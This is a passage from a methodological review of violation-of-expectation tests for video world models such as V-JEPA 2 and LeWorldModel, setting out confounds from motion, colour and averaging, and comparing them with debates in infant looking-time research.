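V-JEPA 2 comes first on surprise and last with the linear probe. The surprise scores are close enough for their order to be partly luck, and the V-JEPA 2 models differ in size, but the table gives no reason to expect that one ranking will predict the other. (The columns have different chance levels, so only the order within each one is meaningful.)

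Video generators show a similar gap between probe and likelihood results. *LikePhys* compared the denoising errors of the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan and found it at chance on IntPhys, yet probes on the much smaller WAN-1.3B classified most videos correctly. Such a generator may encode information that separates possible from impossible events even if it denoises both about equally well. Running both methods on the same version of the model, with the same videos, would show how much of the gap remains without the difference in model size.

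## Checking whether low-level image properties drive the score

A model's prediction error rises with anything that is hard to predict, such as fast motion, fine texture, an unusual colour or changing light. A program can measure these low-level properties without identifying any objects. If one of them differs between the possible and impossible videos, a model can pass a violation-of-expectation test without any expectation about objects. The same problem affects trained probes. Punzo and colleagues note that models can partly solve many tests of physical understanding by using appearance cues, general motion cues and dataset biases.

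Prediction error is related to motion even when nothing impossible happens. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev ran V-JEPA 2 on 273 short windows from ten simulated videos of objects interacting normally. A window's error had a correlation of 0.60 with its average change in colour from frame to frame. This change could therefore account for about a third of the variation in the error, although ten videos are too few for a precise estimate.

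### How the problem survives matching

Matching the videos removes much of the influence of low-level image properties, because the effects of single frames cancel out across a matched set. But a network's error also depends on the order of the frames, and few test sets match their videos exactly.

One video of a pair may contain more motion than the other. If a rolling ball vanishes, the impossible video then shows an empty floor, which may be easier to predict than the ball that keeps rolling in the possible video. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* gives an IntPhys example in which three V-JEPA models had higher error for the possible video at the place where the two videos differed. The paper tentatively attributes this to an object that moved only in the possible video. Here the bias worked against the models, so unequal motion can hide a model's expectation as well as make a model appear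 to have one.

*IntPhys 2* compiled individually rendered frames into compressed videos. Compression treats each file separately, so two videos with the same opening may not have identical pixels there. Clouds and wind also vary between renderings. Researchers can use the repeated renderings in the debug set to check how much a predictive model's surprise score varies when the event stays the same.

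An impossible event often raises the error only slightly, as it did for V-JEPA on the original IntPhys, so a small difference in motion or compression between the two videos could easily determine which one scores higher.

### A ball above a platform or a gap

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev used the crossed design, which pairs each obstacle with each outcome, to separate V-JEPA 2's response to a ball's path from its response to the violation. The ball fell towards a small platform that was either solid or split by a gap. It then stopped at the platform's height or fell past it to a second platform below.

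The 256 configurations varied the ball's size, starting position and time of contact, the camera position, and the colours. Each of the four combinations of obstacle and outcome came in three versions: the original colours, a 30-degree shift in hue throughout the clip, and the same shift starting partway through. This made 3,072 four-second clips. V-JEPA 2 received the first second of each clip and predicted the other three.

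The ball reached the platform about 0.2 seconds into the predicted part. The platform was in the scene from the start, so the model did not have to remember a hidden object, and weak memory cannot easily explain a failure here.

Within each setting, the model made the same prediction for both outcomes, so the outcome closer to that prediction had the lower error. On average, this was falling, whether or not a solid platform was in the way. The table gives the mean error in the original colours, relative to the error for falling in the same setting.

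| | Ball stops | Ball falls |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | +0.0067 (possible) | 0 (impossible) |
| Gap | +0.0069 (impossible) | 0 (possible) |

Subtracting the possible event's error from the impossible one's gives the relative surprise:

Solid platform: 0 − 0.0067 = −0.0067

Gap: 0.0069 − 0 = +0.0069

Average: +0.0001

The error responded quite strongly to the ball's path, but a researcher who reported only the average would conclude that it hardly responded to these events. Testing only the gap would lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the model had detected a ball hanging in mid-air.

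The two relative surprises also show how much each influence contributed:

Effect of the path = (gap − platform) / 2 = (0.0069 + 0.0067) / 2 = 0.0068

Effect of the violation = (gap + platform) / 2 = (0.0069 − 0.0067) / 2 = 0.0001

The path had nearly 80 times as much influence as the violation, based on the unrounded figures. When the hue shift lasted throughout the clip, the relative surprise was −0.0078 on the platform and +0.0075 over the gap. The effect of the violation was then about −0.0002, so its direction was unstable. But the reversal between settings was very clear, since the confidence interval for each relative surprise extended only about 0.0007 either way after adjustment for four comparisons.

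The AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank the clips, shows the same pattern. It was 0.88 over the gap, 0.08 on the platform and 0.50 for all the clips together. An uninformative score would give about 0.50 in each setting. The value of 0.08 means that the model consistently ranked the clips in the wrong order.

### One threshold for both settings

Hristov and colleagues next tested whether the error could be used to classify single clips as possible or impossible. They chose the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy on 24 separate configurations in the original colours, then applied it unchanged to the 256 new ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of possible clips accepted and the share of impossible clips flagged, so chance is 50%.

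| Setting | Possible clips flagged | Impossible clips missed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | 100% | 45.7% | 27.1% |
| Gap | 37.9% | 0.8% | 80.7% |
| Both | 69.0% | 23.2% | 53.9% |

The overall figure of 53.9% has a 95% confidence interval of 52.1% to 55.8%, so it is better than chance by an ordinary significance test. But the rule flags about 73% of all the clips, including every ball that comes to rest normally on a solid platform, so it would be nearly worthless as an alarm. If one clip in a hundred were impossible, the rule would flag about 690 of every 1,000 clips, and fewer than eight of those would be impossible.

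Changing the colours increased the difference in accuracy between the settings. With the hue shift throughout the clip, balanced accuracy was 20.3% on the platform and 84.6% over the gap. With the abrupt shift, it was 17.2% and 85.7%. The overall averages, 52.4% and 51.5%, barely show this difference.

The researchers also tried to predict the relative surprise from the setting, the timing of the hue shift and simple statistics of motion and still content. A linear formula based on these explained about 77% of the variation. Adding the distance between the encoder's final representations of the two clips did not clearly improve the prediction. The setting probably accounts for much of the 77%, since it determines the sign of the relative surprise, so this figure doesn't show how much simple image statistics contribute by themselves.

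### Still frames and changed colours

A clip in which nothing moves should be the easiest to predict. To test this, Hristov and colleagues used 192 videos from Physion++, a collection of simulated scenes in which properties such as mass affect what happens. They divided the videos into 5,177 windows of 16 frames and made three frozen copies of each window, one repeating its first frame, one its middle frame and one its last.

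The frozen copies had higher error than the originals in all three types of scene, by 0.028 on average overall. In a typical video, about 84% of the windows scored no higher than the average of their frozen copies. V-JEPA 2 learned from videos in which something usually moves, so a still clip may be unusual for it. Whatever the reason, a researcher cannot assume that the video with less motion in a pair will get the lower score. The higher error for still clips is the opposite of the bias that *LikePhys* suggested for video generators and frozen cloth.

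This result also makes the correlation with motion harder to interpret. In six of the ten videos from the smaller check, one of the high-scoring windows was almost motionless, and freezing its first frame raised the error further. The researchers selected these windows after looking at the scores, so six out of ten is not an estimate of how common the problem is. But these cases show that the error can peak when no event occurs, and that subtracting an amount for motion would not correct the score.

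For the colour test, the researchers took the middle window of each Physion++ video and either shifted the hue by about 30 degrees or darkened every pixel by a fifth. When the change covered the whole window, the model's error fell by 0.0031 for the hue shift and 0.0027 for the darkening. When it affected only the last four frames, which the model had to predict, the results were too uncertain to show whether the error rose or fell.

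A constant change of colour is mainly a problem for single-video accuracy, since both videos in a pair share it. Information about the future could also reach the predictor in these experiments, so they show what can change that particular score but do not measure how well V-JEPA 2 forecasts from past frames alone.

### Can simple statistics solve the test?

A more direct check is to try to pick out the impossible videos from simple measurements, without a video model. If this works, the test has a shortcut. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev summarised each of 228 videos from IntPhys 2 in 100 numbers covering average colours, colour histograms and differences between frames. They trained one linear probe on these numbers and others on the representations of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2, and tested each probe on scenes it had not been trained on.

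Each video appeared in four versions: the original, one with the hue rotated, one darkened, and one with a single object recoloured. The table gives the probes' accuracy at classifying videos as possible or impossible and at identifying the version.

| Input to the probe | Possible or impossible, all versions | Possible or impossible, unaltered only | Which version |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.9% | 54.8% | 97.7% |
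| VideoMAEv2 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 95.3% |
| Simple statistics | 50.0% | 51.8% | 79.1% |
| Chance | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Across all versions of the videos, V-JEPA 2 led the simple statistics by 7.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 11.8). On the unaltered videos, which a normal test would use, the lead was 3.1 points (interval −1.3 to 8.3). The evidence that V-JEPA 2's representation contains more than simple statistics is therefore modest, and for the unaltered videos it is uncertain. The researchers also corrected how they divided the scenes after seeing earlier results, and their intervals leave out the variation from retraining the probes.

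Simple statistics perform at chance on IntPhys 2, which is some evidence that low-level image properties don't drive the score. But Ghorbani's results on the original IntPhys suggest that a slightly richer set of measurements might reveal a shortcut that these statistics missed.

In the same videos, a physical violation changes a model's representation much less than a change of colour does. The researchers measured how far each change moved the representation, as a share of the typical distance between unrelated videos. In V-JEPA 2's first layer, rotating the hue by 90 degrees moved it by 57% of that distance, while replacing a possible event with an impossible one moved it by 0.7%. In the last layer, the figures were 8% and 2.1%. The network therefore becomes much less sensitive to colour as it processes the video, but the hue change still has nearly four times the effect of the violation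 in the last layer.

### Teleporting or recolouring an object

A test can also compare a physical violation directly with a change in appearance. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small action-conditioned model, which takes a picture and an action and predicts the representation of the next picture. The model has about 15 million weights and learns separately for each environment from recordings of actions and their results.

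Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel in three simulated environments. In TwoRoom, a dot moves between two rooms through a door. In PushT, a dot pushes a T-shaped block, and in OGBench-Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. Halfway through a recording, the researchers either teleported something to a random place or abruptly changed an object's colour. Teleporting, which violates continuity, produced a clear peak in the model's error in all three environments (p < 0.01). The colour change produced a smaller rise that was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the model is more sensitive to physical changes than to visual ones.

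The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks from the p-values. One effect can be significant and another not, even when the two do not differ reliably, and the paper reports no test of the difference. The two changes were also unequal in size. In PushT, for example, the researchers teleported both the dot and the block but recoloured only the block. Two other models in the paper, PLDM and DINO-WM, responded significantly to both kinds of change in TwoRoom and PushT.

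*Two Actions from One State* (2026) repeated the comparison with 100 matched events in each environment and divided the error for teleporting by the error for recolouring. The paper introduces a new model, Fork-JEPA.

| Environment | LeWorldModel | Fork-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| PushT | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Cube | 1.9 | 3.0 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that an impossible jump and a colour change affected the error equally. LeWorldModel's ratio is above 1 in every environment, as Maes and colleagues would expect, but in TwoRoom a jump across the room affects the error only slightly more than a new colour does. Fork-JEPA's higher ratios suggest that training can make the error more specific to impossible motion.

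Hristov and colleagues ran a similar but very small test on V-JEPA 2. In eight simulated scenes, they either moved an object upwards by half its diameter or rotated its hue by 180 degrees. The two changes affected the model's error by nearly the same amount, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

They also examined colour in three action-conditioned models: LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM. Reversing the action while keeping the observed outcome the same raised the error in every model, so all three used the action in their predictions. But changing the hue raised the error too. DINO-WM's mean errors in PushT show how easily motion can obscure this:

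| Condition | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Still scene, original colours | 0.062 |
| Still scene, changed hue | 0.112 |
| Moving scene, correct action | 0.219 |
| Moving scene, reversed action | 0.222 |

Measured against the right baseline, the new hue adds 0.050 to DINO-WM's error, about 16 times the 0.003 that the reversed action adds. The researchers had matched the two changes by how much they altered the pixels. The reversed action has the higher total error, 0.222 against 0.112, but most of that 0.222 is present even when the action is correct. The hue change also added more than the reversed action in LeWorldModel and JEPA-WM.

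### What a defender can reply

An abrupt change of colour itself violates constancy, since solid objects do not normally turn from grey to blue in an instant. *IntPhys 2* counts a change of texture behind an occluder as an impossible event. A model that responds to an abrupt colour change may therefore be responding correctly.

Researchers have interpreted the same response in opposite ways. In *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations*, Khan (2026) trained a version of LeWorldModel on video from a farm robot and tested it with teleporting, reversed video, sudden changes of brightness and swapped colours. Khan treats all four as violations. Training with depth measurements increased the gap between altered and normal clips from 0.092 to 0.135 for swapped colours, and from 0.114 to 0.247 for brightness. Khan interprets this as better physical understanding,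 but acknowledges that any suitable extra training objective might widen the gaps. In the LeWorldModel paper, a strong response to colour would have counted against the model.

Hristov and colleagues accept the point about constancy, so they also tested colour changes that last for the whole clip, in which no object changes partway through. Their crossed test suggests that constancy does not explain V-JEPA 2's behaviour there either. After the abrupt hue shift, the share of falling balls above the threshold dropped from 54% to 34% on the solid platform and from 38% to 29% over the gap. If the model had responded to the shift as a violation, the share should have risen. But a 30-degree shift is fairly mild, and it affected the whole picture instead of one object.

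Colour can also carry useful information. In PushT, the dot is blue and the block is grey. In 233 of 256 recordings, LeWorldModel's error was higher when the researchers coloured the block blue than when they coloured it orange, although the two changes altered the pixels by almost the same amount. The score therefore depends on which colour appears. The model may use colour to tell the dot from the block, which would make a blue block confusing, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

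Another reply is that the crossed test may not generalise far, because it covers one family of simulated scenes with a few cameras and colours, one version of V-JEPA 2, and one context length. It also tests solidity and support, and earlier V-JEPA models had already performed near chance on solidity. The result does not show that a preference for one path explains V-JEPA's high scores on hidden objects in IntPhys, where the matched sets would largely cancel such a preference. It supports the narrower conclusion that a high error from V-JEPA 2 is not, by itself, a sign that something impossible has happened.

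*PhysForce* (2026) trains a video generator by rewarding videos that have low V-JEPA prediction error. It argues that the error measures more than smoothness, because smooth motion can still differ from what V-JEPA learned from real videos. Yet the method also filters out videos that are static, move too much or look degraded, and it ignores regions where nothing relevant changes. Without these precautions, the generator could get a high reward for videos that are merely easy to predict.

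### The order in which to run the controls

It makes sense to run the easiest checks first, because failing one can make later results impossible to interpret. The first five need only the existing videos or altered copies of them.

| Step | Control | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Measure brightness, colour and motion in both videos of every pair | A rule such as "more motion means impossible" gets well over half the pairs right |
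| 2 | Run an untrained network | Some groups of pairs score far above or below 50% |
| 3 | Score several renderings or compressed copies of the same event | The score varies between copies as much as it does between possible and impossible videos |
| 4 | Freeze the frames around a peak in the error | The frozen copy scores as high as the original |
| 5 | Recolour or darken both videos of a pair from beginning to end | The other video now gets the higher score |
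| 6 | Cross the obstacle with the outcome and report each setting separately | The impossible video scores higher in one setting and lower in the other |
| 7 | Apply a fixed threshold to new scenes and colours | False alarms or misses are concentrated in one setting or colour |

A failure at step 1 or 2 is a fault in the videos, and the researcher should rebuild them before testing any model. For a failure at step 3, averaging over several renderings may be enough. If step 4 fails, the researcher cannot count the peak as a response to the event, although the comparison within the pair may still be sound. A model that fails step 6 has not shown sensitivity to the principle, however high its score in the better setting. If it fails only step 7, the researcher can keep the paired result but cannot use the error to judge an unpaired video.

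## Checking when and where the surprise occurs

Most of the surprise scores described so far average a model's error over the whole picture, and often over the whole video. A model can therefore pass a pair because its error was higher in a corner where nothing impossible happened. It can also fail a pair despite responding to the violation, if differences elsewhere outweigh that response. Su and colleagues plotted nearly identical error curves, which suggests that very small differences can decide the result. To find out where these differences come from, a researcher can score only the part of the video in which the violation is visible.

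### How an average misleads

Suppose that the violation is visible in a share w of the patches into which the model divides the picture. The relative surprise for the whole picture is then a weighted average:

S_global = w × S_local + (1 − w) × S_rest

S_local is the relative surprise in the patches that show the violation, and S_rest is the relative surprise in the others. V-JEPA's grid is 14 by 14 patches, or 196 in all. A small ball might cover four of them, so w would be about 2%.

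In an invented example, the ball vanishes and the error in its four patches is 0.100 higher than in the possible video. This adds 0.002 to the average for the picture. If the error in the other 192 patches is 0.003 lower than in the possible video, the global score is −0.0009 and the model fails the pair. If all the signs are reversed, the model passes even though its error at the ball's location is higher for the possible video.

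### Marking the violation

In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai measured how often this occurs in V-JEPA models. They prepared each pair of videos like this:

1. Compare the outline of the relevant object in the two videos, frame by frame. The first frame at which the outlines differ is the onset of the violation.
2. In each later frame, mark every pixel that lies inside the object's outline in one video but not in the other.
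3. Mark every patch that contains any of these pixels. A V-JEPA patch covers two frames, so a difference in either frame is enough.

They then calculated up to three relative surprise scores. The global score uses all the predicted patches. The temporal score uses the whole picture, but only during the violation. The local score uses only the marked patches during the violation.

The outlines determine the marks, so a researcher cannot choose a region because it gives a good result. But the procedure differs between datasets. For Physical Concepts, the test set made for PLATO, the model received the frames before the onset and predicted the rest. The global score also covers only the time after the onset, so it differs from the local score mainly in how much of the image it includes. For IntPhys, the global score averages over sliding windows and the other two scores do not, so this difference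 in procedure could partly explain a gap between global and local accuracy.

Xu and Cai compared four models. They trained one themselves on BabyView, a collection of about 868 hours of video from head cameras worn by children aged 6 to 36 months.

| Model | Training video | Clips processed, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA-B, BabyView | Children's head cameras | 2.7 million |
| V-JEPA-B, SAYCam | Children's head cameras | 0.5 million |
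| V-JEPA-H | About 2 million videos, mostly from the internet | 277 million |
| V-JEPA 2-H | About 22 million videos and images | 406 million |

The two large models have encoders about seven times the size of the BabyView model's, and they processed at least 100 times as many clips. Differences between the large and small models are therefore weak evidence about the value of a child's point of view.

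### The 150 Physical Concepts pairs

Xu and Cai give a full count for the BabyView model after 10,000 of its 83,250 training steps:

| | Local score correct | Local score wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global score correct | 47 | 19 | 66 |
| Global score wrong | 24 | 60 | 84 |
| Total | 71 | 79 | 150 |

Local accuracy is 71 out of 150 (47.3%), and global accuracy is 66 out of 150 (44.0%). The two scores disagree on 43 pairs (28.7%).

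Both accuracies are below 50%, but neither is clearly different from chance, since the standard error for guessing on 150 pairs is about 4.1 points. The local score's small lead is not meaningful either, because if the 43 disagreements were coin tosses, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 19 would occur more than half the time. The model shows no sign of detecting these violations by either measure, and the pairs on which both scores are wrong form the largest group.

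Two of the pairs show how the local and global scores can disagree. In one, the local score was +0.0691 but the global score was −0.0169, so the other patches must have had enough extra error on the possible video to reverse the result. In the other, the local score was −0.0318 and the global score was +0.0007. An ordinary test would count this second pair as a success, although the marked patches had higher error on the possible video and the local score was over 40 times as large in magnitude as the global score.

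### A high score that disappeared

The SAYCam model put about 80% of the continuity pairs in the right order by the global score, compared with about 68% for V-JEPA-H. When Xu and Cai scored only the marked patches, the SAYCam model fell to 54%, while V-JEPA-H rose to 73%. Most of the SAYCam model's apparent success must therefore have depended on error outside the marked patches, so its global score does not show that a few hundred hours of a child's view are enough to learn continuity.

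The size of these changes is uncertain because each concept has few pairs, only 30 if the 150 pairs are divided equally among the five concepts. With that split, the SAYCam model got about eight fewer pairs right and V-JEPA-H got one or two more. Local scoring also did not help on every concept. On directional inertia, in which a ball should bounce off a block at the correct angle, all four models stayed below 50% by both measures.

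Xu and Cai also tracked how often the two scores agreed as the BabyView model learned:

| Training step | Agreement on Physical Concepts |
|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | About 89% |
| 10,000 | 71% |
| 12,000 | About 59% |
| 83,250 (final) | About 89% |

Agreement between the global and local scores is the same in an untrained network as in the fully trained one, so high agreement is not evidence of learning. The formula for the weighted average may explain this. If the error outside the marked patches is nearly the same for both videos, S_rest is close to zero and the global score has the same sign as the local one, whether that sign is right or wrong. In an example pair that Xu and Cai followed through training, the scores in the outer patches first became negative and then returned to about zero, which fits this explanation. The final model's accuracy on Physical Concepts was still near 50%,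 so with such high agreement, both scores must have been wrong on nearly half the pairs.

Their measure of confidence needs similar caution because it averages scores only over the pairs that both methods got right, leaving out the errors. For the local score, this average rose during training. But if a model's scores changed from +0.01 and −0.01 to +0.05 and −0.05, its confidence would rise fivefold while its accuracy stayed at 50%. On IntPhys, local accuracy rose only from about 50% to the mid-50s.

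### Where infants look and when their pupils widen

Infant researchers face the same problem, because total looking time does not show which part of a scene held a baby's attention. Yeung, Denison and Johnson (2016), in *Infants’ Looking to Surprising Events*, used an eye tracker to find out. They showed 19 infants, aged about 8 to 11 months, three containers of ping-pong balls. One held only red balls, one held only yellow balls, and one held an equal mix. A woman then drew a ball from a covered container. The study tested responses to likely and unlikely draws, not object permanence.

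Infants looked at the whole scene for almost the same time whether the ball's colour was impossible, possible or certain (p = 0.99). But after an impossible draw, they looked longer at the drawn ball and its container than at the other containers. This preference was weaker after a possible draw (from the mixed container) and not reliable after a certain one.

The evidence is weaker than it first appears. The main statistical analysis tested whether infants looked at different regions depending on which container the woman had used, but the result would also be positive if infants just looked at whichever container she had last touched. The link with surprise therefore depends on a preference that was significant in one condition and not in another. Directly comparing the strength of the preference across the three conditions would be more convincing.

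Pupil size can show when a response occurs. Sirois and Jackson (2012), in *Pupil Dilation and Object Permanence in Infants*, repeated the rotating-screen experiment with ten-month-olds, showing both sizes of swing with and without a box. Infants again looked longer when the screen swung through the box, but they also looked longer at full swings in general and at any event with a box. These two preferences can produce the original result without any expectation about the box. Suppose a full swing adds four seconds of looking and a box adds three. Infants then look longest at the impossible event, but a full swing adds the same four seconds when there is no box. The crossed platform-and-gap test found the same kind of bias in V-JEPA 2, whose error depended on the ball's path instead of the violation.

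The changes in pupil size over time also favoured this perceptual explanation, and Sirois and Jackson concluded that their results did not support object permanence at ten months. The finding conflicts with Baillargeon's control groups, in which younger infants showed no overall preference for the full swing without a box. Pätzold and Liszkowski add that Sirois and Jackson did not test older children, who should have shown the effect. Without that check, we cannot rule out that the pupil measure failed in this experiment.

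Measuring a response over time also requires choosing a time window. In *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025) measured the pupils of 21 infants aged nine to ten months as they looked at pictures of expected and unexpected outcomes, including violations of solidity. They averaged pupil size from 2 to 3.5 seconds after each outcome appeared and found no difference (p = 0.94). They repeated the analysis with many combinations of time windows, filters and exclusion rules, and very few gave a significant result. Picking the best window afterwards would carry the same risk as picking a model's best context length.

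Xie and Alanwar tested the timing of the video model V-JEPA 2's responses with films of magic tricks for which people had rated their surprise. They calculated the response in six ways for three sizes of the model, and it matched the moments people found surprising no better than the amount of motion in the film did. The films have no matched versions in which nothing seems impossible, so the researchers could not subtract the ordinary difficulty of predicting each scene. In one collection, only 3 of 99 surprising moments came within a second of a closed hand detectably reopening, so a score restricted to the hand would usually miss the moment that surprised viewers.

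### When the evidence is an empty place

The 18-month-olds in Pätzold and Liszkowski's study responded to an unexpectedly empty doorway, which looked exactly the same as when they expected it to be empty. A method that marks differences between two pictures would mark nothing in the doorway.

The example of the toy train has the same problem. Xu and Cai's procedure would place the onset when the train emerges from behind the screen in the possible video, because the outlines first differ there. It would mark the train's ordinary exit and leave out the empty stage, where the violation becomes apparent. The method works better when an object is visible at the end of the possible video and missing from the impossible one, because the object's outline then marks where it should have been.

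The information in a patch also doesn't always come from that part of the clip, because V-JEPA's encoder combines information from the whole clip. In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, for example, the patches of a closed box carried information about the ball inside. So error outside the marked patches may still be a response to the violation. In Xu and Cai's examples, the differences spread beyond the marked patches most clearly in the two large models.

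Local scoring can even make the problem of unequal motion worse, since it keeps exactly the patches in which the two videos differ. If a moving ball is harder to predict than an empty floor, the two effects combine like this:

Ball disappears: S_local = effect of the violation − extra difficulty of the ball

Ball appears: S_local = effect of the violation + extra difficulty of the ball

If the extra difficulty is the same for appearances and disappearances, averaging their local scores leaves only the effect of the violation. Researchers should therefore report both scores as well as their average.

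Another control is to run the test without ever showing the object, as Xie and Alanwar did in their hidden-ball experiment. Immediately after they hid a stationary ball, V-JEPA 2's prediction was closer to the version with the ball in all 60 scenes. But this was still true in 67% of scenes when they had never shown a ball, so much of the apparent success did not require memory. About half a second later, the figures were 63% when they had shown the ball and 7% when they had not. The later result is much better evidence that the model retained something about the ball, although its raw score is lower.

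## What a surprised response shows about grasping a principle

A model's error may be higher for the impossible video in the right place and at the right moment without showing what the model has learned. To conclude that it grasps a principle such as object permanence, a researcher needs four premises:

- The response is reliably stronger for the impossible event.
- The violation causes the difference, and no other feature of the two events does.
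- The response reflects an expectation about the object, not just a mismatch with a remembered picture.
- The expectation applies to objects in general, including those in unfamiliar scenes.

Infant researchers have disagreed about these premises for decades, and many objections to results from models have a precedent in that dispute.

### Perceptual explanations of longer looking

In 1998 the psychologist Marshall Haith argued that researchers should rule out every perceptual cause of long looking before crediting infants with concepts. According to *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024), Haith also suspected that a baby watching an odd event feels little more than vague unease.

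The rotating-screen experiment has a more specific weakness, because the impossible event repeated the full swing that babies had already watched during habituation. Babies who have not finished taking in an event often prefer to keep looking at it, and only later prefer something new. Their longer looking at the impossible event could therefore reflect a preference for a familiar movement.

Bogartz and colleagues tested this idea with 36 infants aged about five and a half months. They habituated one group to a full swing with no block, another to a short swing that stopped at a block, and another to a full swing through the block. Every infant then saw all three events, plus a short swing with no block. The researchers modelled looking time like this:

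Looking time = L ± S ± B ± P

L is the general level of looking. S is the effect of the swing's novelty. It has a plus sign if the swing differs from the one in habituation and a minus sign if it is the same, so a preference for the familiar swing makes S negative. B works the same way for the presence of the block. P is the effect of surprise, with a plus sign for the impossible event and a minus sign for the possible ones.

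In the original experiment, infants habituated to the full swing without a block. The model then predicts:

Impossible event: L − S + B + P

Possible event: L + S + B − P

Difference: 2P − 2S

Infants will look longer at the impossible event if it surprises them (P is positive) or if they prefer the familiar swing (S is negative). Comparing only these two events cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

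In the new experiment, adding P did not improve the model's fit (p = 0.92). Infants looked at the impossible event for 14.9 seconds on average, and at the three possible events for 14.9 to 16.9 seconds. The group that repeated the original procedure looked longer at the possible event (18.7 seconds against 13.9), but the difference was not significant. With only 12 infants in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of surprise.

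A second experiment varied familiarity directly. Fifty-two infants watched either the full or the short swing, without a block, three or seven times before seeing the same four test events. The last column, calculated from the published averages, shows how much longer the infants looked at the new swing than at the familiar one.

| Familiarisation | Infants | Extra looking at the new swing |
|---|---|---|
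| Full swing, 3 times | 11 | −6.9 seconds |
| Short swing, 3 times | 14 | −8.5 seconds |
| Full swing, 7 times | 14 | +1.2 seconds |
| Short swing, 7 times | 13 | +7.7 seconds |

Infants who had seen the full swing three times looked longer at the impossible event than at the possible one with the block. Those who had seen it seven times did the opposite. This is good evidence that familiarity can produce the original result, though surprise may still have played a part in the original experiment.

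Younger babies seem to need more trials before their preference changes. Bogartz (2000) cites a study by Thomas Schilling in which four-month-olds preferred the familiar swing after seven trials and the new one after twelve. Cashon and Cohen tested older infants after thorough habituation and also found a preference for novelty, with no sign that impossibility affected the infants' preference.

Rivera, Wakeley and Langer proposed a different cause in 1999, a preference for more motion. They left out habituation, and infants still looked longer when the screen swung through the block. But infants also looked longer at a full swing than at a 112-degree swing when there was no block, so that preference could explain both results.

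Paulus (2022), in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, also cites a 2006 simulation by Schöner and Thelen that reproduced the rotating-screen results using only activation and inhibition, with no conceptual understanding of objects. A system can therefore show the expected pattern in this experiment without grasping permanence or solidity.

### What the replies establish

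Margoni and colleagues, one of whom helped to invent the method, point to the control groups. If infants simply prefer the repeated swing, they should prefer it with or without a box in its way, but Baillargeon's infants showed no overall preference when there was no box. The familiarity account also predicts that babies who are slow to habituate will look longer at the impossible event, since they have taken in less of the swing. At three and a half months, however, it was the fast habituators who looked longer. These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Bogartz and Rivera, so rotating-screen experiments alone cannot settle the dispute.

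Another reply is to leave out familiarisation. Wang, Baillargeon and Brueckner did this in 2004, and four-month-olds still looked longer when a wide object disappeared completely behind a narrow screen. This rules out a preference created by earlier trials, but not a natural preference for one of the events, such as the one Rivera and colleagues proposed, so a control condition is still necessary.

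Needham and Baillargeon's 1993 experiment had both features. Without any familiarisation, infants aged four and a half months looked longer when a hand released a box in mid-air and it stayed there than when the hand released it on a platform. The difference disappeared when the hand kept holding the box in the same two positions.

Infants' responses can also change when they receive a possible explanation. In one experiment, five-and-a-half-month-olds looked longer when a tall toy rabbit passed behind a screen without appearing in a high window than when a short rabbit passed behind it. In 1997 Bogartz and two co-workers suggested that the infants looked only at the strip of screen level with the rabbit's face, which for the tall rabbit included the new window. But when infants first saw two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, they no longer looked longer at the tall-rabbit event.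 The window was still there, so the strip account does not explain the change. The infants may have concluded that two rabbits were involved.

Other evidence comes from what infants do after a surprising event. In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson reported that 11-month-olds tended to bang a toy that had apparently passed through a wall and to drop one that had apparently floated. The infants also learned new information about the surprising toy more readily. Their 2017 paper, *Expectancy violations promote learning in young children*, extended the work on learning beyond infancy.

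General arousal does not easily explain why the infants' actions matched the violation. In *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, Perez and Feigenson (2022) compare arousal with a search for an explanation and favour the latter. But 11-month-olds are old enough to search for hidden objects, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence about four-month-olds.

Paulus argues that researchers should abandon the method because long looking can reflect fear, preference or anticipation as well as surprise, and because surprise does not show that an infant has the particular knowledge being tested. Older children sometimes fail active tasks that test the same knowledge, as the two-year-olds did in the shelf experiment by Hood and colleagues. Paulus asks how anyone could disprove the claim that infants have hidden knowledge if its defenders can blame every failure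 on an overly demanding task.

Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend the method's validity in a reply to Paulus. Margoni and colleagues object that Paulus confuses the method with particular interpretations of its results. They argue that young infants fail to search for a hidden object because it is hard to remember the object and plan how to retrieve it at the same time. This explanation works well for Piaget's task, where the object is hidden under a cloth, but less well for the failures of two-year-olds who only had to reach for one of two cups.

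Knowledge may also come in degrees, and a weak memory may be enough to affect looking but not reaching. In *Familiarity Breeds Searching*, Shinskey and Munakata found that infants, who usually prefer new objects, preferred familiar ones when reaching for hidden objects. This would make sense if familiar objects leave stronger memories.

### Which arguments apply to models

The familiarity argument does not apply directly to a video model like V-JEPA. Its weights stay fixed during the test and it carries nothing over from one video to the next, so repeating an event cannot change later scores. Familiarity from training can still matter, because the model may predict events that resemble its training videos more accurately.

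The argument about motion does apply, because V-JEPA 2 had higher error for one path in the platform-and-gap test whether or not that path was possible.

Paulus's objection about looking and surprise mostly does not apply to AI models, because a model's surprise score directly measures how far the observation departed from its prediction. The difficulty is inferring from that departure what the model knows.

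One defence of the infant studies is less useful for models. Margoni and colleagues reject the strip explanation partly because infants are unlikely to ignore a window about seven times the size of the rabbit's face. Researchers have much less reason to call a strange strategy implausible in a neural network. For example, most of the SAYCam model's apparent success on continuity depended on error outside the part of the picture that showed the violation. Model researchers therefore need more controls than infant researchers do, but they can run thousands of trials because fatigue is not a limit.

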